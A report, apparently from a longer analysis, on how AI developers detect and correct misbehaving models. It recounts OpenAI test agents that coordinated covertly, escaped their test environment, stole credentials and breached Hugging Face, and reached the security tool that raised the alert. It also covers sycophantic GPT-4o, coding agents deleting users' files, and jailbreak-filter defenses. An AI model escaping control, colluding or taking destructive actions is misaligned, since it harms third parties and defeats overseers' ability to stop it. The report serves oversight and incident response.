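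Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, unlike the organizations that Anthropic contacted after its own incidents. OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI staff. By his account, OpenAI found some credentials during an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them because of the attack.

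The main intervals are:

- 68 days from the first message between agents to the decisive alert
- 54 days from the first internet access, and roughly from the internal team's sighting, to that alert
- 22 days from the advice not to stop the run to that alert, with the break-in at Hugging Face starting 14 days after the advice
- 9 days from the start of the break-in to OpenAI's recognition that its agents were responsible
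- 5 hours and 34 minutes from the decisive alert to the first stopped runs
- 2 days from the decisive alert to public disclosure

### Where the 68 days went

Somebody at OpenAI saw the message board and the forbidden internet access about two weeks into the 68 days. For the other 54 days, four-fifths of the total, the company had the information but did not act on it adequately. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity. I think the record is more embarrassing for OpenAI than that, because staff did spot it at least twice.

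The decision of June 27 is the hardest to understand. The alert was correct, and in the investigation that followed, responders traced it to the right test and found the message board. On-call staff still advised against stopping. They may have had a good reason, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers and a scan of the network could have looked like part of the exercise. But OpenAI has not published the reason. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

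On July 5 the company treated the outage as a security incident affecting a server. Responders found signs that somebody had taken over the server, and they repaired it competently. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call responders had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. So the company fixed the infrastructure but did not address the models' behavior.

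The delay on July 19 was much shorter but still gave the agents time to do damage. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on the package server, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next morning. An intruder that can reach the monitoring system may be able to make the next alert less likely, so hours of deliberation can also weaken detection.

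Some work also continued after the order to stop. OpenAI fully blocked new ExploitGym runs on July 20. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but staff found another version still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

If OpenAI had stopped a single test on June 27, it would have lost some computing time and perhaps a few days. The later stop was far more disruptive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its Astra model and that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Nobody could have known all this on June 27, but a developer that considers only the immediate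 losses from stopping will stop too late.

### Would the monitors have caught it?

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

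According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak of confidential data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come by the early hours of July 10.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One of them reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", which even a simple monitor could flag. But OpenAI's monitors, like Anthropic's new blocking monitors, had the benefit of hindsight, since the company improved their recall using what it had learned from this incident. No outsider has confirmed the result either. METR investigated the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

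Even a perfectly timed page would have left the decision to people. If they had needed five and a half hours, as on July 19, they would have stopped the tests with most of a day to spare, but the page would have changed nothing if they had judged the case as their colleagues did on June 27.

OpenAI makes similar claims about its product safeguards. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested from the incident. Models were also over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of a public product. The 68 days are therefore a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would detect misbehavior in ChatGPT. There is less reason to expect a quicker decision to act, since OpenAI was slow to pause even an internal test, although visible harm to customers would add pressure.

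### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure. It aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. The most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. For these alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and they may end an experiment sooner. OpenAI is building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

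In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule requires someone to show that continuing is safe. The formula above supports this requirement for internal tests, where a mistaken pause does little harm.

If the rule had applied on July 19, responders would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 if they were paged at the same time as the alert, or by 13:03 if notification took the full half hour. Both times are well before 14:43, when the agents read the secrets. But it is unclear whether that alert would have counted as grave, because it was about unusual use of login credentials and its connection with ExploitGym emerged only later. The June 27 alert, about a network scan, might have been graded even lower.

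The rule therefore depends on how well the severity levels are defined, and in August OpenAI was still developing triggers for them. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or test runs, and getting around another organization's security controls. What the internal team saw in May would have met the first two. This is to be expected because OpenAI wrote the list after the incident, and the next problem may look different.

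OpenAI has published no record of how the rule performs. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many grave alerts staff receive, how many are false, how often staff clear one within 30 minutes, and how long they take to pause the activity when they don't. The number of cleared alerts that later proved genuine would be especially useful. A responder who has interrupted colleagues' work for several false alarms may start to accept weaker proof that the next one is false. OpenAI also says only that it "expects" a pause, and has not said what happens if staff let the activity continue.

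### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

A pause is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to let junior staff on the night shift order one. Restarting can expose people to the same problem again, so it should need stronger evidence and a more senior decision. The July restart relied on insufficient evidence. Tests resumed two days after the incident opened, when responders had established that the server was repaired but not why the agents had attacked it or whether they would do it again. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

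OpenAI now promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its new protocol also covers isolating systems and notifying affected outsiders. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately, even lower-risk cybersecurity tests, before letting it resume with conditions on network access and monitoring.

Formal rules may not show who makes decisions in practice. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to management, and a board committee that oversees safety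 and security, but neither replaces a person on duty who can stop a run at any hour.

The decision involves more people when the product is public. Lawyers may worry about contracts, and customer support has to explain the outage. Microsoft advises companies to set up and test communication channels between these departments before an incident.

### What other developers have prepared

Public evidence about other companies is thin. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked developers about their emergency plans in a 2025 survey. Two of the answers are informative:

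- OpenAI said that it could roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. It also reported formal response plans, thresholds for escalation, response leads and on-call rotations.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a live emergency drill, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours.

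Z.ai's answer is more specific. Z.ai commits to 12 hours, and developers rarely commit to a number. The 12 hours cover applying a rollback but not deciding on one. Both answers are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's shows how little such a description can predict. OpenAI had on-call staff and escalation thresholds in 2025, but the following June its on-call staff received a correct alert and let the test continue.

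The institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so outsiders could not check who had authority to shut a model down or how quickly that person was supposed to act. The companies may still have had internal plans for responding to incidents, since responding is a different task from reporting and companies keep many security procedures private.

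Anthropic's same-day halt to its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 shows that someone there had the authority to stop them and used it, though OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier probably made that decision easier. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, but that disclosure is little evidence of how long the company took to decide what to do.

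Drills could supply some of the missing evidence if developers published the results. Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with an AI-specific scenario, such as a new type of harm or a problem with no clear cause. A useful drill would give the on-call team an ambiguous alert like the one on June 27, mixed in with a normal day's false alarms, and measure how long it takes somebody to order a pause. The drill should not begin by announcing an emergency, because participants most need to practice deciding whether there is one.

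## Corrections that need no training: new instructions, switched-off features and rollback

Developers can correct a deployed model without any training by rewriting its standing instructions, switching off part of the product, or restoring an earlier version of the model. The first two can take effect within hours. Rolling back a large public model is slower, and the best-documented rollback took about a day.

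### New instructions

A system prompt is text, so developers can edit it without changing the weights or reloading the model. Engineers save the new text in a central configuration, the servers fetch it, and new conversations start with it. This can take minutes, but testing the new wording takes longer, and a cautious developer first tries it on a small share of traffic, so a few hours is often more realistic.

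An edit to a model's instructions doesn't reach everyone. An agent in the middle of a long task may keep the instructions it started with. Businesses that use the programming interface usually write their own system prompts, so a change to the developer's chatbot doesn't affect them. If the instructions come inside a program that customers install, each customer has to update the program.

Developers can train a model to follow instructions that they can edit later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this approach for computer use, in which the model clicks and types on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on which actions need the user's confirmation, and supplies that policy in the system message. If a problem appears, the company can rewrite the policy without retraining the model.

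Even a well-prepared model treats an instruction as an influence on its answers, not as a lock. A language model computes how likely each possible continuation is, given all the text so far. Write s for the system prompt, x for the user's messages and θ for the weights. The probability of a bad answer is then

P(bad | s, x, θ)

An engineer who edits the prompt changes only s. The user still controls x, and θ still contains whatever training put there, so the probability of misbehavior usually falls without reaching zero. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 2% of 100 million conversations a day, and a new instruction cuts that to 0.2%. The chatbot would still flatter people in 200,000 conversations a day. That may be tolerable as a stopgap for flattery, but not for deleting databases, where the developer would do better to remove the model's permission to delete.

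According to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, OpenAI's models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. As an emergency fix, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding assistant, not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared four times in the prompt, which suggests that the engineers did not trust a single mention to work. It did not address the cause. WaveSpeed says text containing the habit had already gone into training data, and GPT-5.5 was in training before anyone noticed.

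A new instruction can also damage something that worked before, because the model responds to the whole prompt at once. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 did this. In July, a prompt change also weakened a safeguard in OpenAI's Codex, the automatic reviewer, which is a second model that checks risky actions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the change had altered the reviewer's policy and its use of tools, and that OpenAI restored the previous version on July 13. Urgent edits are especially risky because engineers have the least time to test them.

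### Grok in May and July 2025

In two incidents, changed instructions caused Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, to misbehave, and changing the instructions again corrected the problem.

xAI said someone changed the Grok reply bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed the same day, and the replies had largely stopped by the next. The problem probably lasted less than a day, but xAI did not say when it fixed the prompt, so a more exact figure would be a guess.

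On May 15 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could inspect them, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok was to be blunt, not mind offending people, and match the tone of the posts it answered. When those posts were hateful, Grok's replies were too. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that the faulty instructions were active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, and that its staff had noticed the bad replies that morning. The instructions therefore stayed active for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem.

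To find the responsible lines, xAI's engineers removed instructions from the prompt and compared the results, which is much quicker than searching for a cause in the weights. None of the lines looks disastrous by itself, and a reviewer might well have approved them. They caused harm in combination with hostile posts, which a reviewer reading only the prompt would not see.

The May safeguards may have helped to end the second incident, but they did not prevent it or clearly speed up the correction. xAI traced the fault to code that fed the bot its instructions. A review process that covers only the main prompt would miss a change to that code.

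A later incident took two weeks or more to correct, compared with 16 hours in July. From late December 2025, users had Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases minors, into sexualized pictures. X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and announced on January 14 that it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing. The cases differ because users wanted these pictures and the company first had to decide to restrict a popular feature, but there is no evidence here that xAI got faster.

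### Switching off features and limiting use

On July 8, 2025, xAI also stopped Grok from posting text replies on X while engineers worked on the instructions. A pause like this usually relies on a feature flag, a setting that the product's software checks before it offers a feature. An engineer turns the flag off, and each server stops offering the feature the next time it checks. This is more reliable than instructing a model not to run code, for example, because the model may still run it if the servers provide the tool.

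Switching off a feature removes it for everyone, including the great majority who were using it without trouble. A separate switch for each tool keeps that loss small.

Having many switches makes it harder to predict what each one will do. While investigating complaints about the quality of Codex, OpenAI staff removed more than 60 feature flags to narrow the search for a cause and were removing 80 more, according to the company's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. Sixty independent on-off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations (2^60). Nobody can test them all, so a switch unused for a year may do something unexpected in an emergency.

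Developers can also leave a feature on and limit how much people use it. This helps less than one might expect before anybody has found the fault. In the earlier monitoring example, multiplying the daily number of faulty interactions by the average wait gives the average number of them before the first true flag:

N·p × 1/(N·p·s·r) = 1/(s·r)

The number of faults that occur before the first true flag does not depend on traffic, N. If the monitor reads 1% of interactions and catches half the faults it reads, that number is about 200. Halving traffic halves the daily harm but doubles the wait for the flag. A usage limit reduces the number of faults before detection only if the monitor keeps reading the same number of interactions, and so covers a larger share of them. In the example, halving traffic would raise the share to 2% and cut the number of faults to about 100. After detection, halving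 traffic halves the harm done during each hour of investigation.

Closing individual accounts doesn't address a fault in the model. The developer can instead restrict access to a group that can tolerate the risk, but it then has to know who belongs to that group. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the company cut off everyone.

### What a rollback needs

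A rollback replaces the model itself. It can remove behavior that came with an update even if investigators can't find the cause, but it requires more preparation than the other two corrections.

The developer must have kept a version that it knows to be good, in the relevant respect at least. It must also have the computing capacity to swap versions while the service keeps running. Engineers normally take a batch of servers out of use, load the old weights, check that they work, and move on to the next batch. If they replace a fraction f of the servers at a time and each batch takes b hours, the rollback takes about

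T = b/f

If a company rolled back 5% of its servers at a time and each batch took 72 minutes (both figures are invented), the full rollback would take 24 hours. With enough spare capacity to roll back 20% at a time, it would take six. A company with a complete second set of servers already running the old version could redirect traffic almost at once, but few companies would want to leave that much expensive hardware idle.

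During a gradual rollback, some users still get the faulty model. If the rollback spreads evenly over 24 hours, the total harm is about the same as in 12 hours of full exposure. A quick edit to the prompt is therefore useful even when a rollback is certain.

The old model also has to work with the current product's tools and saved memory, and with tasks the newer model left unfinished. Automatic switching between models carries a similar risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a safety mechanism had moved the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed. One suspected case is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to rehearse a rollback on unfinished tasks as well as on new conversations.

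### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used both a prompt edit and a rollback in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic (too quick to flatter users and agree with them). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives one of the fullest public timelines of a correction to a chatbot, and shows that the company had a warning before releasing the update.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

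Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were not looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The model did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

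The correction went as follows:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching usage and feedback, it was clear to the company that the behavior was not acceptable.
- Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt.
- On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. It went gradually to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

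About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. Detection took about three of those days. OpenAI made a first correction within hours of recognizing the problem and completed the rollback within about two days. This is quick for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. The large audience probably helped, because the flattery was common and people could show each other examples. A rare fault would have given OpenAI much less evidence.

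Copies of the prompt that users extracted at the time show that the Sunday edit replaced an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to be honest and direct and to avoid flattery. OpenAI says the edit reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures. Willison described it as a temporary fix, which seems right, since the company went ahead with the rollback the next day.

The rollback also had drawbacks. It withdrew the whole update, so it removed any real improvements in memory or fresher data along with the flattery. It also restored a model that OpenAI described only as more balanced, and earlier concerns about sycophancy in GPT-4o had been about versions like that one. In some cases the product's memory of a user had made the flattery worse, and restoring old weights does not by itself erase that memory.

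If the testers' doubts had stopped the launch, the exposure window would have been zero. OpenAI has since committed to treating personality and other behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers. Together, these measures could shorten exposure more than a faster rollback would.

### Customers who stay on a named version

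The faulty update was to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. Many businesses instead have their software request a particular named version, because a sudden change to the model can break a working product. These customers avoid bad updates but can also miss corrections.

If the fault is in the named version itself, the developer can put an older model behind its own chatbot, but the customer's software will keep requesting the faulty one by name. The customer has to read the notice, test a replacement and edit the settings. *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes, gives an idea of the work involved. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on August 31 for people who sign in through ChatGPT. It asked customers to update workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks before then.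 GPT-5.4 would remain available through the API after that date.

This was a planned retirement, so a month's notice was reasonable. In an emergency, the developer could withdraw the named version at once, which would break the software that depends on it, or quietly answer requests for it with another model, which would defeat the purpose of named versions. If the developer instead left it available with a warning, the last term of the exposure window, the time for a correction to spread, would depend on the slowest customer.

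The same conflict arises with installed programs. Vaughan advises teams to stay on a version of Codex they have tested, because the fault in the automatic reviewer came with an update. A team that followed this advice early enough would have avoided that fault but also missed the July 16 update, which improved the detection of dangerous deletion commands.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

That update came during a run of complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported that it had deleted nearly every file on his Mac. The software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a working product. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three accounts of data loss. In one, the damage began after the model had finished the requested task.

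OpenAI had seen this kind of behavior before release. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes an internal case from the system card in which a user asked the model to delete three remote machines numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it stopped what was running on machines 5, 6 and 7 instead and deleted working files. According to Vaughan, the rate of destructive behavior in OpenAI's simulations was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If 0.019% were the rate per action, a user whose agent took 5,000 actions would have a 61% chance of at least one destructive event, and many of those events would be minor or run into a safeguard. Vaughan's claim that a heavy user will inevitably have one within a working week is therefore too strong, though some serious losses were close to certain across all of OpenAI's customers.

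Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions on July 16. Willison quotes him as saying that they happened most commonly when the user had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or the automatic reviewer, and the model tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder. $HOME is a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and the model deleted that folder by mistake. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, but Sottiaux said only that this was the most common pattern, after looking at "a handful of reports".

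The sequence of corrections is fairly clear, though some of the dates are only upper limits:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9 | OpenAI published the full system card for GPT-5.6 |
| By July 12 | The press reported the loss of Shumer's files |
| July 13 | OpenAI restored the earlier instructions of Codex's automatic reviewer |
| July 16 | A Codex update recognized more forms of forced deletion. Sottiaux explained the cause and announced further measures |
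| By August 20 | Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode unintentionally |

Vaughan dates the first reports to July 14, but a news story among his own references appeared on July 12. The July 13 repair may have been unrelated to the deletions, because the connection is Vaughan's own and the reviewer was switched off in the pattern that Sottiaux described. The first correction clearly aimed at dangerous deletions came about four days after the first press report.

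According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux announced new text in the developer message (standing instructions much like a system prompt), guidance toward safer permission settings, and additional safeguards. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions against overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, and in tests the model avoided overwriting slightly less well than GPT-5.5. Those tests covered conflicting edits, not personal folders, so the old instructions might not have prevented the July losses. Still, OpenAI seems to have removed cautionary instructions and then had to add similar ones back.

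Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Decoder, describes the two changes in the table's last row. The check on deletion commands is probably the most valuable correction, because it works even if the model repeats its mistake. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous summary, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse settings like $HOME and trained the model further to avoid destructive behavior. If these accounts are right, the company started with the fast layers of correction and moved to the slow ones over about five weeks.

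OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6. Its release notes at the end of July recommended other GPT-5.6 models as replacements for GPT-5.4. A rollback would have taken a more capable model away from everyone and would not have ended the deletions. Users had described similar losses with GPT-5.4 months earlier in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One had asked Codex to clear unnecessary files from a project folder and lost 700 GB from across the drive. Complaints have continued with newer models. In the bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 in costs. This account is unconfirmed and involves a different mistake, so it doesn't show that the July corrections failed.

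### Stopping harm does not undo it

None of these corrections restored any lost files. Shumer could not recover his, according to 鹭羽. Lemos had asked for a small amount of test data, and after running its tests the model started cleaning up without being asked. Lemos fared better only because he had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

The developer's response time hardly matters to an individual victim of this kind of fault. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 450 a second. No developer could have noticed the problem and changed a prompt in that time. A correction four days later protects other users, but the first victim can recover only the files that have surviving copies. Somebody who backs up every 24 hours loses 12 hours of work on average, and up to 24.

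The backups also need to be out of the agent's reach. On April 25, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database of the company PocketOS and the backups stored on the same volume. Vaughan (2026), in *The Nine-Second Database Deletion*, writes that the crisis lasted 30 hours. It ended well because the hosting company, Railway, had internal disaster backups. These were not an advertised part of its service, so neither the model's developer nor its customer could have counted on them.

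Software installed in advance can make some of these actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent or the user can return to an earlier state. With a system like this, the user could recover a deleted home folder. It would not have protected PocketOS's data, which an agent deleted through a single request to Railway's servers, because a file system on the user's computer does not control those servers.

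## Updating filters from a few examples

A filter can be more selective than switching off a whole feature, because a developer can train it to recognize the bad cases and let the rest through. The developer leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small classifier, which can take less than an hour. Developers have mostly used this method against jailbreaks, so most of the evidence concerns misuse by users.

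### How a filter works beside the model

A filter is usually a separate, smaller language model. An input filter reads the user's message before the main model answers. An output filter reads the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop the answer partway. The filter scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

Engineers can therefore train a new filter, test it on saved conversations and deploy it without changing the main model. If the new filter performs badly, they can restore the old one. They can also lower the threshold without retraining, but the filter will then block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

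Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. For example, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. Language models write example conversations of both kinds, and the filter learns from them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the filters launched with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered only biological weapons at first. A filter with a narrow scope spares most users from wrongful refusals but doesn't protect against anything outside that scope.

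### The rapid-response method

People have publicly broken some of the best defenses against jailbreaks within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore proposed that developers stop relying on a filter that resists every attack. They should instead watch for new attacks and block each whole family after seeing a few examples. The method has four steps:

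1. The developer observes one or a few successful jailbreaks of a new kind.
2. A language model summarizes the strategy behind each example and writes many variants of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer updates the defense using the original examples, the variants and a set of harmless prompts.
4. The developer tests the updated defense on attacks it has not seen, and on harmless requests.

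To measure how well this works, the researchers built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. They ran each strategy on three sets of 100 harmful requests. One set supplied the examples, another tested the same strategy on new requests, and the last tested an altered version of the strategy that was not included in the examples. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all protected by the same input filter. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

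The researchers compared five ways of updating the defense:

- **Fine-tuned filter.** They trained the input filter further on the jailbreaks and variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Text patterns.** A language model wrote search patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that fit one.
- **Embeddings.** Software turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier separated the harmful ones from the rest.
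- **Examples for the filter.** The system looked up the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt and showed them to the filter, which needed no training.
- **Defensive text.** The system added a reminder to the user's prompt before the main model read it.

The fine-tuned filter did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for known kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for the altered versions, averaged over the three models. For example, a 60% success rate would fall to 0.25% after a 240-fold cut and to 4% after a 15-fold cut. Text patterns also worked well against known attacks after one example, but lost much more of their effect when the attack changed.

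Most of the fine-tuned filter's advantage came from the variants. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of variants. Using a more capable language model to write the variants also helped this filter, though less consistently.

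All five defenses refused more harmless requests than the original system did. Peng and colleagues describe the increase as minimal for the fine-tuned filter, but this is partly because they set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate on the training data. The harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter probably benefited from training on prompts similar to those in the test. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often the filter would refuse people whose legitimate work resembles a forbidden subject.

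These were early results under favorable conditions. The researchers prepared the test attacks in advance, but a real attacker can see what an updated filter blocks and try something else. They also warned that attackers who knew how the defense was updated might design attacks around it.

### Anthropic's use of rapid response

Anthropic adopted the method for the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test closer to real use. The company took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier filter and split them by date. It generated variants of the prompts in the first half, trained a filter on them, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% before the update to 0.53% after it.

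This 20-fold reduction is much smaller than the 240-fold reduction in the laboratory, and probably a better guide to practice, since the later prompts came from people who kept inventing new ones. At a success rate of 0.53%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts are conspicuous, so a developer that also watches for suspicious accounts may ban the attacker first.

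The update caused the filter to wrongly flag 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. These questions are unusually close to the forbidden subject, so ordinary users would see far fewer mistakes. Anthropic expected that adding harmless advanced biology examples to the training data would fix much of the problem.

Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Putting it into production could then take days. Anthropic's plan allowed one to ten days for adjusting existing filters and weeks to months for attacks that required a new kind of defense. Even if training and evaluation took no time, the company would save only two or three hours of those one to ten days.

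### Refusal rates and computing costs of newer filters

The first version of Anthropic's filters cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but refused 0.38% of real requests and added about 23% to the cost of computing. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 380,000 refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both the refusal rate and the added computing cost.

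The researchers found that attackers could get past filters that judged questions and answers separately. They replaced these with a filter that reads the answer together with the question, which made attacks harder but required more computation. They then put a filter that uses less computation in front, so that the second filter had to examine only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block. The researchers tried this version on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025.

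| System | Computing cost (previous filters = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious flaws found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two separate filters in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by a filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The previous filters in the table are a later version of the filters that refused 0.38% of requests. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

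The cost saving is large and well supported. The evidence for better protection is thinner. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, but at the previous filters' rate they would have expected only about 3.7, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not, so the evidence may be even weaker. Expert testers outside the main program also found ways to get past the two-filter version on all the questions, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

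The probe also makes the filter less independent of the main model, because it reads that model's internal activations. A developer that changes the model's weights will probably have to retrain the probe, and engineers would need a matching probe for an older model before rolling back to it.

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users can have many of their requests refused. If 0.05% of all requests were refused, and all of those came from users who send 1% of the requests, those users would have 5% of their requests refused. Anthropic chose to accept far more refusals on some subjects when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says the model's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and describes testing it with the question "What is protein?"

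### Getting the first example

Laboratory measurements of response time start when the developer already has an example of the attack, but finding one can take much longer than training the filter. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier Anthropic filter on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. In an earlier program, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype.

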